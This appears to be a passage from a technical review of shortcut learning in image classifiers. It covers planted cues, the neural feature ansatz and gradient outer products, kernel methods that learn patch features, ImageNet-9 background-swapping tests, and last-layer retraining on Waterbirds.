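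Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network can rely more on an easy cue than on a more reliable one. They trained a five-layer network on lists of 32 binary numbers instead of images. Half of the numbers contained a linear cue, and the other half contained an XOR cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the linear cue agreed with the label 80% of the time, the network still relied on it more than on the XOR cue. They measured reliance on each cue by making the other cue useless in the test data and checking accuracy. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem concerns the same kind of pair, but their shortcut is nearly always right. The preference for the linear cue in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment could partly reflect how hard XOR is to learn from only 256 training examples.

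### Size, colour and the number of examples

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how often it agrees with the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They drew a circle and a square at random positions on a 224×224-pixel image, coloured each shape to indicate the label, and varied the circle's size. When each colour agreed with the label 90% of the time, a ResNet-18 relied on the larger shape, and did so more strongly the larger it was. When the circle was four times as available as the square but its colour was less predictive, the network still relied on the circle more than the statistically best classifier would, which weighs the cues only by how predictive and how correlated they are.

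They also derive a rule for two-layer ReLU networks in the kernel regime. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$, where $a_i$ is the factor by which cue $i$ is scaled up in the input and $\mu_i$ measures its reliability. A cue that is right 90% of the time has $\mu=1.28$, and one that is right 80% of the time has $\mu=0.84$, so the network is more sensitive to the less reliable of these two cues once it is scaled up more than about 1.5 times as much as the other. The proof uses a quadratic approximation of the ReLU kernel, and the difference between the two sensitivities first appears in a ninth derivative, so the rule is better evidence for the direction of the preference than for its size.

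Under the same assumptions, a linear network shows no such preference. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, seem to contradict this, since they find that linear networks do favour shortcuts. They model the training pictures as clusters, with most pictures in clusters that share the shortcut. If the cluster centres $\mu_k$ are orthogonal, the trained network gives the direction of cluster $k$ a weight of size

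$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{V + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the pictures and $V$ is the average variance within clusters. For centres of length 1 and $V=0.1$, a cluster with 45% of the pictures gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. If $V$ is close to zero, both get a weight of 1.

The two results are compatible because the theorem of Hermann and colleagues assumes very little variance within each class. The results also concern different advantages that a cue can have. In the clusters, the shortcut dominates because it occurs in more pictures, and the formula describes the best linear fit to such data. In the pictures of circles and squares, a cue dominates because it is larger, and the network departs from the best fit.

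The most direct test on backgrounds uses Waterbirds. Hermann and colleagues sampled training sets in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time and varied how often the background did. As the background became more reliable, the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks rose on birds with matching backgrounds and fell on birds with mismatched ones, and both changes were much larger than an optimal classifier's would be. They then made the background harder to use by enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour. Each change raised accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds. Because the background still agreed with the label just as often, this is good evidence that a background's area and colour cause part of the network's reliance on it.

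### A planted patch as the cue

The smallest planted background is a 3×3-pixel patch, which Lim and colleagues put in the corner of 95% of the MNIST digits from 0 to 4 and 5% of those from 5 to 9. They trained a small convolutional network to tell the two groups apart, then split its output into components that the network should learn at different speeds, according to the kernel approximation. In their example pictures, the components learned fastest responded to the corner patch in MNIST and to the background in Waterbirds. This matches the proofs in which networks learn the shortcut first, though the theory behind the components assumes that features stay fixed.

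Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, used a planted patch to test whether methods for explaining a prediction can find the true cue. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of the sheep pictures in a training set of sheep and cows, then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on the set. The network soon relied on the square and often classified sheep as cows in the test pictures, which did not have the square.

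They applied Grad-CAM, a standard method that highlights the regions of a picture that contributed to the prediction, to one of these misclassified sheep. It highlighted mainly the sheep. The cue was the missing square, which the map couldn't highlight because it wasn't in the test picture. A user who saw only the map might conclude that the network used the right part of the picture and merely confused two animals.

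Bacha and George therefore traced the error to the training pictures. For a test picture and a training picture, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to all the weights and took the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\text{test}),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\text{train})\big).$$

If $S$ is high, a training step on the training picture would also lower the loss on the test picture. Computing how $S$ changes with each pixel of the training picture gives an influence map. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures showed sheep with the red square, and their maps were brightest on the square.

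To check that the maps identify pixels that matter, they kept only the most influential pixels of a CIFAR-10 training picture, replaced the others with the average colour, and took one training step on the result. When they kept 20% of the pixels, the step lowered the loss on the test picture by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels, and at 70% it was no longer statistically clear.

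They also trained a small convolutional network on dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10, varying the share of training dogs with the planted patch from none to all in 17 steps. Then they tested it on ships with the patch, which were not in the training data. As the patch became more common among the dogs, the network classified more of these ships as dogs, and a larger share of the brightest pixels in the influence maps lay inside the patch. Accuracy on dogs without the patch held up until nearly all the training dogs had it.

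Both results fit the calculation by Qiu and colleagues, in which the exceptions allow a network to learn the object. The patch perfectly predicts "dog", but some training dogs lack it, so a network can learn to recognize dogs and still classify a ship by the patch in its corner. The influence maps for each setting came from only five test ships, with ten training pictures for each ship, and Bacha and George knew in advance which cue to look for.

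### What pasted pictures leave out

These experiments are informative because the images are controlled, but that control also makes the images unlike ordinary photographs. A rectangle pasted onto a plant photograph has sharp edges that a network might use to locate the object. An ordinary photograph has no such border, and the object shares lighting and shadows with its surroundings. Karp and colleagues acknowledge that their construction limits how realistic the images can be.

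Planted backgrounds are also irrelevant or misleading by design, like the plants behind a ship or the red square, whereas real surroundings are often useful. For example, water makes a blurry white shape more likely to be a boat than a van. A network that uses the water will classify most photographs of boats correctly but will fail on the few that show a boat on a trailer. Experiments that count any use of the background as an error can't measure how much of that use helps.

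Most of the pictures are also small, and the tasks have between two and ten classes, far fewer than ImageNet. A five-block transformer on 32×32-pixel pictures has few background tokens and few layers in which to mix them. Shi and colleagues found that the highest-scoring patches in full-size transformers lie mostly in the background, but none of the planted-image experiments tested whether this also happens in small transformers.

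## Measurements of what convolutional filters amplify

Besides measuring a network's errors on images with planted backgrounds, researchers can examine its weights to see which patterns each layer's filters amplify. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* proposes that the filters in every layer amplify the patch directions that most change the network's output. This rule is an ansatz, an educated guess supported mainly by measurement. It extends a similar rule that Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* for networks whose first-layer neurons each take the whole image as input.

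### The filter covariance and the gradient outer product

Let the rows of a matrix $W$ be the filters of one layer, so $Wx$ lists their responses to a patch $x$. Up to scale, $W^\top W$ is the uncentered covariance matrix of the filters. For 3×3 colour patches, it is 27×27. This matrix determines the layer's total squared response to any patch, since $\|Wx\|^2 = x^\top W^\top W x$.

The other matrix describes the output. For patch $p$ of picture $i$, the gradient $\nabla_p f(x_i)$ lists how fast the output $f$ changes as each number in the patch changes. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is, up to scale,

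$$G = \sum_i \sum_p \nabla_p f(x_i)\,\nabla_p f(x_i)^\top .$$

For a unit vector $u$, $u^\top G u$ adds up the squared effects on the output of nudging each patch along $u$. In deeper layers, the patches consist of the previous layer's responses. The ansatz is that after at least one epoch of training, $W^\top W$ is proportional to $G$ in every convolutional layer.

Part of this agreement is automatic. The network's output depends on a patch $x$ only through $Wx$, so changing the patch in a direction orthogonal to every filter can't change the output. By the chain rule, each gradient is $W^\top q$, where $q$ is the gradient with respect to the filter responses, so $G = W^\top Q W$, where $Q$ is the sum of the matrices $qq^\top$. The ansatz further assumes that the directions the filters amplify are also the ones the later layers use. There is some reason to expect this, because gradient descent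 changes a filter more when its response has more effect on the loss.

### An example with two directions

Take 100 pictures of two patches each, where each patch has two entries. The object patch is $(y, 0)$, with $y=\pm1$ the label, and the background patch is $(0, 2)$ or $(0,-2)$ at random. Start with all filter weights at zero and take one gradient step with a squared-error loss. Every filter becomes a multiple of the label-weighted sum of the patches,

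$$s = \sum_i y_i \sum_p x_{i,p} .$$

The object adds up to 100, while the random backgrounds mostly cancel and leave a total of about 20 in size. With $s=(100,20)$, $W^\top W$ is a multiple of

$$s s^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 10000 & 2000 \\ 2000 & 400\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every gradient is $W^\top q$, so it is also a multiple of $s$, and $G$ is therefore proportional to the same matrix. The squared response to a step in the object direction is 25 times the squared response to an equally long step in the background direction, even though the background patches are twice as long as the object patches.

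If the sign of the background matches the label in 95 of the 100 pictures, the background adds up to $2\times(95-5)=180$, and the filters amplify it 3.24 times as much as the object. The two matrices still agree perfectly, because the rule holds for any direction that changes the output, whether it comes from the object or the background.

The theorem in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* generalises this example. It covers one step on the full training set from zero weights, for networks whose output initially responds equally to every patch. The agreement is exact because all the filters point along $s$, so both matrices contain only that direction. The theorem does not cover later steps, when filters point in different directions.

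### Correlations in trained networks

The main evidence is the Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices after training. The table also gives results from Radhakrishnan and colleagues for fully connected networks.

| Network and training data | Layers measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and VGG13, ImageNet | Every convolutional layer | Above 0.9 in each |
| Other VGGs and ResNets, ImageNet | Every convolutional layer of the VGGs, one per block of the ResNets | Mostly above 0.9 |
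| SimpleNet, a small convolutional network, on five image datasets | Every convolutional layer | Mostly above 0.9 |
| Fully connected, 121 tasks on tabular data | Five layers | Median above 0.85 |
| Fully connected, detecting rosy cheeks in photographs of faces | First layer; four later layers | 0.99; above 0.78 |

The ImageNet networks are the strongest evidence because they were trained for accuracy, not to test the ansatz. The correlation was lower in ResNets with random weights, so training produces much of it. In shallow networks on ten datasets, larger patches slightly weakened the correlation. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each neighbourhood, strengthened it.

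The researchers computed each patch's response under $W^\top W$ and under $G$ and displayed the results as images. In VGG11 and AlexNet, both matrices highlighted objects and their edges. The first layer applies the same $W^\top W$ at every position, so it responds equally to identical edges on a cow and on a fence. Patches in deeper layers cover more of the picture, so those layers could respond to a whole leg or head, but the correlations don't show whether they do.

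### A kernel machine that learns patch features

If the gradient outer product captures what filters learn, it should be possible to learn features without training filters at all. A kernel machine predicts the label of a new picture from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training pictures. In the convolutional kernels used here, the similarity of two pictures comes from inner products $x_p^\top z_p$ between their patches. The convolutional recursive feature machine (ConvRFM) replaces these with $x_p^\top M z_p$ and learns $M$ as follows:

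1. Start with $M$ equal to the identity matrix and fit the kernel machine to the training labels.
2. Compute $G$ for the fitted predictor, over all patches of the training pictures.
3. Set $M = G$ and fit again, for up to five rounds.

A deep version then draws random filters with covariance $M$, applies them and a nonlinearity to the images, and repeats the procedure on the result. Neither version uses backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients for all of a network's weights.

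The main directions of $M$ resembled edge detectors, and a matrix learned on house numbers also detected edges in ImageNet photographs. The researchers then tested a noisy-background task similar to the one on which Karp and colleagues had found fixed kernels weak. They placed black and white bars or handwritten digits at random positions on Gaussian noise. At high noise levels, both versions of ConvRFM and the convolutional networks were far more accurate than the fixed kernel. On the digits, the deep version improved on the single-layer one by up to 5%. Since $M$ acts linearly on each patch, it presumably reduces noise by shrinking directions that the digits don't use. The networks in Karp and colleagues' proof instead remove weak responses with a threshold.

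On ordinary datasets the gains were uneven.

| Test accuracy | Fixed kernel | ConvRFM | Deep ConvRFM | Three-layer convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 81.38% | 85.02% | 87.28% | 84.48% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 91.76% | 93.02% | 93.02% | 93.35% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 86.01% | 86.73% | 87.60% | 88.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.74% | 67.97% | 67.97% | 64.90% |
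| CIFAR-100 | 37.64% | 37.64% | 37.64% | 29.78% |

Learning $M$ helped on the datasets where the small convolutional network also beat the fixed kernel. It made almost no difference on the two CIFAR datasets, where the network did worse than the fixed kernel and so had no advantage for $M$ to reproduce. Only the CIFAR images show animals and vehicles in front of varied scenery, so the evidence that $M$ suppresses background comes mostly from tests with artificial noise.

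*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a linear version the learned matrix stays close to the one infinite data would give, with an error at every round that shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ examples of dimension $d$. The theorem concerns whole inputs that vary equally in all directions, which image patches don't.

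### When the two matrices disagree

A high correlation at the end of training does not explain how the weights got there, and even the form of the relation depends on the network. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks of $L$ linear layers under idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If adjacent layers start out balanced, meaning that $W_\ell W_\ell^\top = W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1}$, then throughout training

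$$W_1^\top W_1 = G^{1/L} .$$

If $G$ is 100 times as large in one direction as in another, the first layer's squared response differs between those directions by a factor of 10 in a two-layer network and only about 2.5 in a five-layer network. If the starting weights are not balanced, the relation emerges over time when training includes weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights toward zero.

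The same researchers gave a two-direction example in which no power works. The function $\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)$ needs just two ReLU neurons, one per input, so $W^\top W$ is the identity matrix and treats all directions alike. But when both inputs are positive, a step along $(1,1)$ raises both terms, and with inputs spread evenly around zero

$$G = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

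which is three times as large along $(1,1)$ as along $(1,-1)$. Yet the cosine similarity of the two matrices is 0.89, and their Pearson correlation is exactly 1. Matrices with four entries are an extreme case, but the example shows that a high correlation does not prove proportionality. In one of their experiments with five linear layers, the cosine similarity between $W_1^\top W_1$ and $G^{1/5}$ was already 0.915 before training.

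Adding a third neuron with weights $(1,1)$ and an output weight of zero makes the relation hold exactly without changing the output. The filter covariance therefore includes filters that have no effect on the prediction.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the guess with a condition that must hold when training with weight decay has come to rest. At that point the pull of the loss on the weights exactly balances the weight decay, of strength $\lambda$. Multiplying this balance by $W^\top$ gives, for a layer with inputs $h_i$ and losses $\ell_i$,

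$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n (\nabla_{h}\ell_i)\,h_i^\top .$$

The same algebra works for a convolutional layer with an extra sum over patches, though the experiments used fully connected networks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this formula generally matched the trained weights better than $G$ did. Its correlation with the weights was low for most of training and rose sharply near the end, so it describes the final weights but gives little information about how they develop.

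Their theory also explains why $G$ usually comes close to the trained weights, but they built a case where $G$ fails. The target is $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, and all but one in 100,000 inputs equal $(1,1,0,0)$. At that input only $x_1$ and $x_2$ affect the output, so they dominate $G$. The weights also have to fit the rare other inputs, and the coefficient of $x_3x_4$ is 50 times as large, so the weights lie mostly along $x_3$ and $x_4$. The cosine similarity with the trained weights was below 0.068 for $G$ and 0.994 for the new formula. In a photograph collection, $G$ could similarly give too little weight to an object feature that appears in very few pictures.

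The choice of optimizer can also keep the squared weights from being proportional to $G$. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports tests of ReLU networks trained with polar updates, the kind Muon uses. In these tests, 83% to 90% of $G$ lay along the relevant directions, compared with 29% to 50% of the squared weights. If the two matrices were proportional, these shares would be equal. The paper did not compare the squared weights with powers of $G$.

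Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, requires only that the two matrices share their main directions, even if the strengths of those directions differ. In fully connected networks on regression tasks, the matrices could agree partly because separate mismatches inside the network cancelled out. Cutting the loss about a thousandfold did not reduce the mismatch between the weights and the pattern of active neurons. Nyström concludes that alignment depends on the layer and is not a universal result of training.

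Fitting the data well does not guarantee that filters match gradients either. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that, for a target that depends on one direction, every exact fit has the same $G$, even if its hidden neurons point in other directions. Any match must therefore come from the path that training takes.

### Amplifying the wrong thing

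Radhakrishnan and colleagues think the ansatz explains why networks learn spurious features. They put a small star in the corner of 1,000 pictures, gold for trucks and black for planes. The trained network's first-layer matrix was large only at the star. On a smaller set of 500 planes and 53 trucks, also with stars, the network fitted the training pictures while test accuracy was still about 80%. Further training strengthened the weights on the star and raised test accuracy to 99.38%. The test pictures evidently had the same stars, so the higher accuracy reflected more reliance on them.

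They also trained a network that detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.79% accuracy. The matrix had large values around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.66%, but replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%, so the network relied mostly on the eyes.

A fully connected layer has separate weights for every pixel, so its matrix can show which parts of an image affect its output, such as a corner or the eyes. A convolutional layer uses the same filters at every position, so its matrix can show a preference for a texture or colour but not where in the picture it occurs. To find out whether a green edge comes from the grass or the cow, one has to apply the filters to pictures and see where they respond, or swap the background.

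### Deriving the features from the training dynamics

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, by Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), starts from gradient descent instead of the finished weights. If all weights start very small, and later layers start smaller than earlier ones, the layers barely interact at first. Each filter $w$ then changes at each step by approximately

$$\eta\, c_0\, u + \eta\, c_1\, C\, w, \qquad C = \frac{1}{nP}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{p=1}^P y_i\, x_{i,p}\,x_{i,p}^\top ,$$

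where $P$ is the number of patches, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are random numbers that differ between filters, and $u$ is the average of the patches weighted by their labels. Up to scale, $u$ is the vector $s$ from the two-direction example. The matrix $C$ contributes further directions. Along an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the filter grows or shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to $\lambda$. As $c_1$ can have either sign, the directions with the largest $|\lambda|$ win.

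For a direction $v$, $v^\top C v$ is the average of $y\,(v^\top x)^2$, which compares the squared responses in the two classes. Clutter that is equally strong in both classes cancels regardless of its strength, but grass that appears mainly with one class does not. In the two-patch model, the object patch $y\mu$ has the same squared response in both classes, so it must be detected through $u$ rather than $C$.

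With limited data, clutter cancels only approximately. Dandi and colleagues estimate that a direction becomes learnable when the number of images exceeds about $r^2 D/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the direction's true correlation with the label, $r$ is the variance scale of the competing directions, and $D$ is roughly how many directions have at least that variance. Halving the correlation therefore quadruples the number of images needed. This threshold plays much the same role as the signal-to-noise thresholds in the two-layer proofs, and it applies to each layer in turn. In a fully connected version trained to tell CIFAR-10 animals from vehicles, individual directions emerged near the predicted numbers of images.

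The Neural LoFi algorithm computes $u$ and $C$, keeps the strongest directions, passes the result through random filters and a nonlinearity, and repeats this for the next layer. On CIFAR-10 patches, it produced a colour filter, then edge and contrast filters. One feature responded to edges in general at the first layer but only to more specific patterns in later layers. With few images or few training steps, Neural LoFi's test error matched or beat gradient descent's, but gradient descent did better with more of both.

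ConvRFM must fit a predictor before computing $G$, so it can find only directions that the predictor uses. Neural LoFi measures correlation with the label directly. In a two-level artificial task with inputs of dimension $d$, it provably recovers the hidden features from about $d^{2.5}$ examples, while recursive feature machines appear to need about $d^4$, based on the corresponding argument. For $d=100$, these are 100,000 and 100 million examples, ignoring constants.

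Of these theories, Neural LoFi applies most directly to patches, but it covers only the early phase of training that starts from tiny weights. It matched gradient descent more cleanly when the layers were trained one at a time than when they were all trained together.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, derived exact formulas for one gradient step in a network of any depth, without activation functions or patches. They track how similar two inputs are at each layer. The step adds a single new component to this similarity, along the same label-weighted sum $s$. Its strength in layer $\ell$ is proportional to $\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)/6$, which is 1, 5 and 14 for the first three layers, so deeper layers change faster.

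This change improves on a well-tuned model without the new features only if the inputs vary more strongly along some direction than others and that direction also predicts the target. In images, a uniform background that correlates with the label would meet both conditions as easily as the object would.

*A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2022) models each input as a sum of patterns. A few of these determine the label, and the rest are background patterns independent of it. The patterns overlap across the whole input instead of occupying separate patches. Shi, Wei and Liang prove that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent finds the relevant patterns, while a model with fixed features would need exponentially many features.

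*Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (2023) studies patches in convolutional networks with one hidden layer. Training these networks changes how much weight each pair of patch positions has in the similarity between two images. This requires both small filters and shared filter weights. With small filters alone, the network ignores correlations between different patches, and in a fully connected network, training only rescales the whole similarity. The weight of each pair of positions is the same for every image, so training could favour the centre of the frame if objects usually appear there, but the weights couldn't adjust for an image with an object at the edge.

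## Background-swapping tests of trained ImageNet classifiers

Measurements of filters do not show whether a classifier's answer depends on the background, such as grass. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues tested this in *Noise or Signal* (2020) by swapping the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs. Researchers still use their test set, ImageNet-9, in 2026.

### How ImageNet-9 takes photographs apart

Xiao and colleagues sorted 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training and 450 test pictures for each. They kept only pictures in which ImageNet's annotators had drawn exactly one box around an object. A program called GrabCut then traced the object's outline inside the box. They also manually removed badly cut objects from the test set, along with backgrounds that still showed a member of the class.

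They made seven altered versions of the pictures from these parts. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on each version after three kinds of training. Random guessing would give 11%.

| Test pictures | Trained on ordinary pictures | Trained on four times as many ordinary pictures | Trained on objects with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.95% | 96.32% | 73.23% |
| Object on black | 63.23% | 84.12% | 74.89% |
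| Object on a background from its own class (Mixed-Same) | 73.80% | 89.90% | 71.33% |
| Object on a background from a random class (Mixed-Rand) | 53.58% | 75.60% | 71.53% |
| Object on a background from the next class in the list (Mixed-Next) | 48.77% | 71.21% | 71.09% |
| Background with a black silhouette of the object | 42.22% | 55.78% | 26.72% |
| Background with a black box over the object | 32.94% | 34.02% | 15.33% |
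| Background copied over the object's box | 40.54% | 43.60% | 14.62% |

The first network classifies 41% of images correctly when the object is missing. Its accuracy is 20 percentage points lower on objects with a random background than on objects with a background from their own class. Xiao and colleagues call this difference the background gap.

Quadrupling the number of training photographs raised accuracy on objects against black by 21 points, but accuracy on the copied-over backgrounds by only 3. The background gap shrank from 20 to 14 points. In separate runs, Xiao and colleagues varied the size of the training set 16-fold and the gap hardly changed, which would be expected if the extra photographs repeat the same combinations of animal and scenery. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by 2.3 points. This small effect fits the argument of Hong and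 colleagues that finer labels make a network learn more features.

### Pictures that need their background, and the worst background for each object

Xiao and colleagues also compared predictions picture by picture. The network trained on ordinary pictures classified 35% of the test pictures correctly with their original backgrounds but incorrectly with random ones. They conclude that the network needs the original backgrounds to classify these pictures correctly, which is probably too strong, because a random background can also mislead it. The same network lost 32 percentage points of accuracy on random backgrounds but 23 on black ones, which suggest no other class.

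For 87.5% of the objects, a search over backgrounds found at least one that led a ResNet-50 to predict the background's class. Some backgrounds misled the network far more often than others. The most effective background taken from an insect picture made it label 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

The 87.5% figure depends on the number of backgrounds tried. With 3,000 backgrounds, a 0.07% chance of each one causing an error would be enough to reach it, if the chances were independent. The figure is therefore useful for judging the risk from someone who picks backgrounds to cause errors. Mixed-Rand is a better guide to the harm done by a random background.

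Searching separately for every object and network also gives each network a different test, so their scores can't be compared. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, looked for one hard test that works for many networks. Li cut eight kinds of object out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and pasted them onto eight kinds of background, such as sky, grass and buildings. A pairing assigns each kind of object its own kind of background. Li used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest of the 40,320 possible pairings, then tested it on other classifiers and new photographs. Average accuracy was 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one.

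Most of that drop came from airplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea. Among the classifiers used for the search, accuracy on airplanes was 51 points lower in front of buildings than on plain grey, but only 4 points lower in front of clouds. No background had much effect on accuracy for dogs. Unfamiliar scenery can't be the whole explanation, because buildings appear in 37% of COCO's airplane pictures. Walls and windows may make the plane's outline harder to pick out, in which case much of the drop comes from clutter rather than a misleading association.

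### What cutting and pasting adds

A pasted object has rough edges and sometimes a rim of its old background, and either could change a prediction. Mixed-Same controls for this because its objects were cut out in the same way. In the network with the larger training set, accuracy fell by 6.4 points from unaltered pictures to Mixed-Same and by another 14.3 points from there to Mixed-Rand. Nearly a third of the total drop occurred without a change in the background's class. Some of that third may still be a real effect of context, because a duck matches a random lake less well than the lake it was swimming on.

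Background-only pictures can also reveal the label through the size of the hidden object. A ResNet-50 trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on background-only pictures in which a box covered the object, twice the rate of guessing.

Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, painted the object white in one test and replaced the background with white or a texture in another. On VOC12, a standard set of labelled photographs, accuracy was 95% on the originals, 75% on white backgrounds and 46% on textured ones. Both replacements remove the same scenery, so the 29-point difference between them comes entirely from what took its place. Any single measure of reliance on the background therefore depends on the replacement chosen. For this reason, Piekarek and Szyc (2025), in *ImageNet-BG*, use several, placing ImageNet objects on real scenes, textures, white,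 black and random noise.

Li checked whether pasting itself affected the classifiers by cutting out each object and blending it back into its own photograph. A classifier failed the check if its number of correct answers on 800 such pictures changed by more than 8. On the new photographs, 6 of the 20 held-out classifiers failed, and Li left them out of the averages above. Pasting therefore affects some networks, but it matters much less for comparisons between pairings, since blurring the pasted edge or trimming a pixel off it changed the drop by at most 0.3 points.

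### Accuracy and background dependence since 2020

Xiao and colleagues reported in 2020 that more accurate classifiers depend less on backgrounds. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on pictures that showed only a background, but their accuracy rose faster on pictures with swapped backgrounds, and the background gap tended to shrink.

Sehwag and colleagues found the same two trends in 32 networks. When the object was painted white, a ResNet-18 still named the right one of 1,000 classes in 0.89% of pictures, and a much larger and more accurate network did so in 5.88%. These rates are far lower than on ImageNet-9 because a kennel suggests a dog but not which of a hundred breeds. Replacing the background also reduced accuracy less in the more accurate networks. Part of the rise from 0.89% to 5.88% may come from imperfect labelling. If the annotators boxed only one of several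 ants, the others stayed visible, and a better network is more likely to recognise them. Sehwag and colleagues compare every network with the ResNet-18 to cancel such errors, but this works only if the errors help all networks equally.

Newer models do much better on ImageNet-9, but their background gaps vary widely. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) tested two DINOv2 models in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports results for an encoder trained on images paired with text. The table compares these models with the least and most accurate of the five ImageNet-trained networks that Xiao and colleagues tested.

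| Model | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 network with 67.9% ImageNet accuracy | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| 2020 network with 80.0% ImageNet accuracy | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |
| DINOv2, Base size | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 |
| DINOv2, Large size | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 |
| Image-text encoder of 2026 | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 |

One of the 2020 networks already had a gap of 6.0, so progress by this measure has been slow. The larger DINOv2 model makes 2.2 times as many errors on Mixed-Rand as on Mixed-Same, compared with 1.5 times for the more accurate 2020 network in the table. The DINOv2 model makes few errors overall, but the background causes a larger share of them.

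The image-text encoder's gap may come partly from the test method. Researchers freeze the encoder and train a simple classifier on its output, using unaltered ImageNet-9 pictures in which the background helps predict the label. The classifier can therefore learn to use the background even if the encoder represents the object well.

Li's 40 classifiers, with ImageNet accuracies from 63% to 89%, support the 2020 finding more directly. Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy tended to lose more on the hardest pairing, with a rank correlation of −0.80 on the new photographs (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). On those photographs, five classifiers trained with extra data lost 4.6 points on average, compared with 7.2 for those trained only on ImageNet.

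More accurate models still make errors because of the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports how often this happens in CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. When the object was made smaller, the rate was 50.7% for one small model and 30% to 33% for the largest ones. Higher image resolution barely reduced it.

### Retraining only the last layer

A large background gap can mean that a network never learned the object, or that it learned the object but gives the background more weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that retraining only the last layer is a simple way to tell these cases apart.

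The last layer of a classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. If some of these features respond to the object and others to the background, the score is roughly

$$z = a\,o + b\,g,$$

where $o$ is the evidence from the object, $g$ is the evidence from the background, and $a$ and $b$ are weights in the last layer. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a picture was indeed close to the sum of its scores for the bird and for the background. Ordinary training makes $b$ large when the background predicts the label. On a set of pictures in which every combination of bird and background is equally common, the background predicts nothing, so the best value of $b$ is zero.

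Their method follows directly from this:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small balanced set, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

The method repeats its last step on ten random balanced subsets and averages the results. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The best earlier method, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst combination, reached 91.4%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination is in the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

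In a second experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues measured how much the networks had learned about the object before any retraining. They varied how often the background matched the bird during training, then tested the networks on birds with backgrounds and on birds against plain grey.

| Training pictures | Worst-combination accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-class accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
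| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches bird | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that saw no exceptions in training recognised birds on grey almost as well as the network trained only on birds on grey (last row). The grey-only network could not have learned any link between bird and background from its training pictures, yet it scored only 75.2% when backgrounds appeared, about the same as the network trained with 95% matching. In any background-swapping test, therefore, a drop in accuracy can also come from clutter that the network never learned to ignore.

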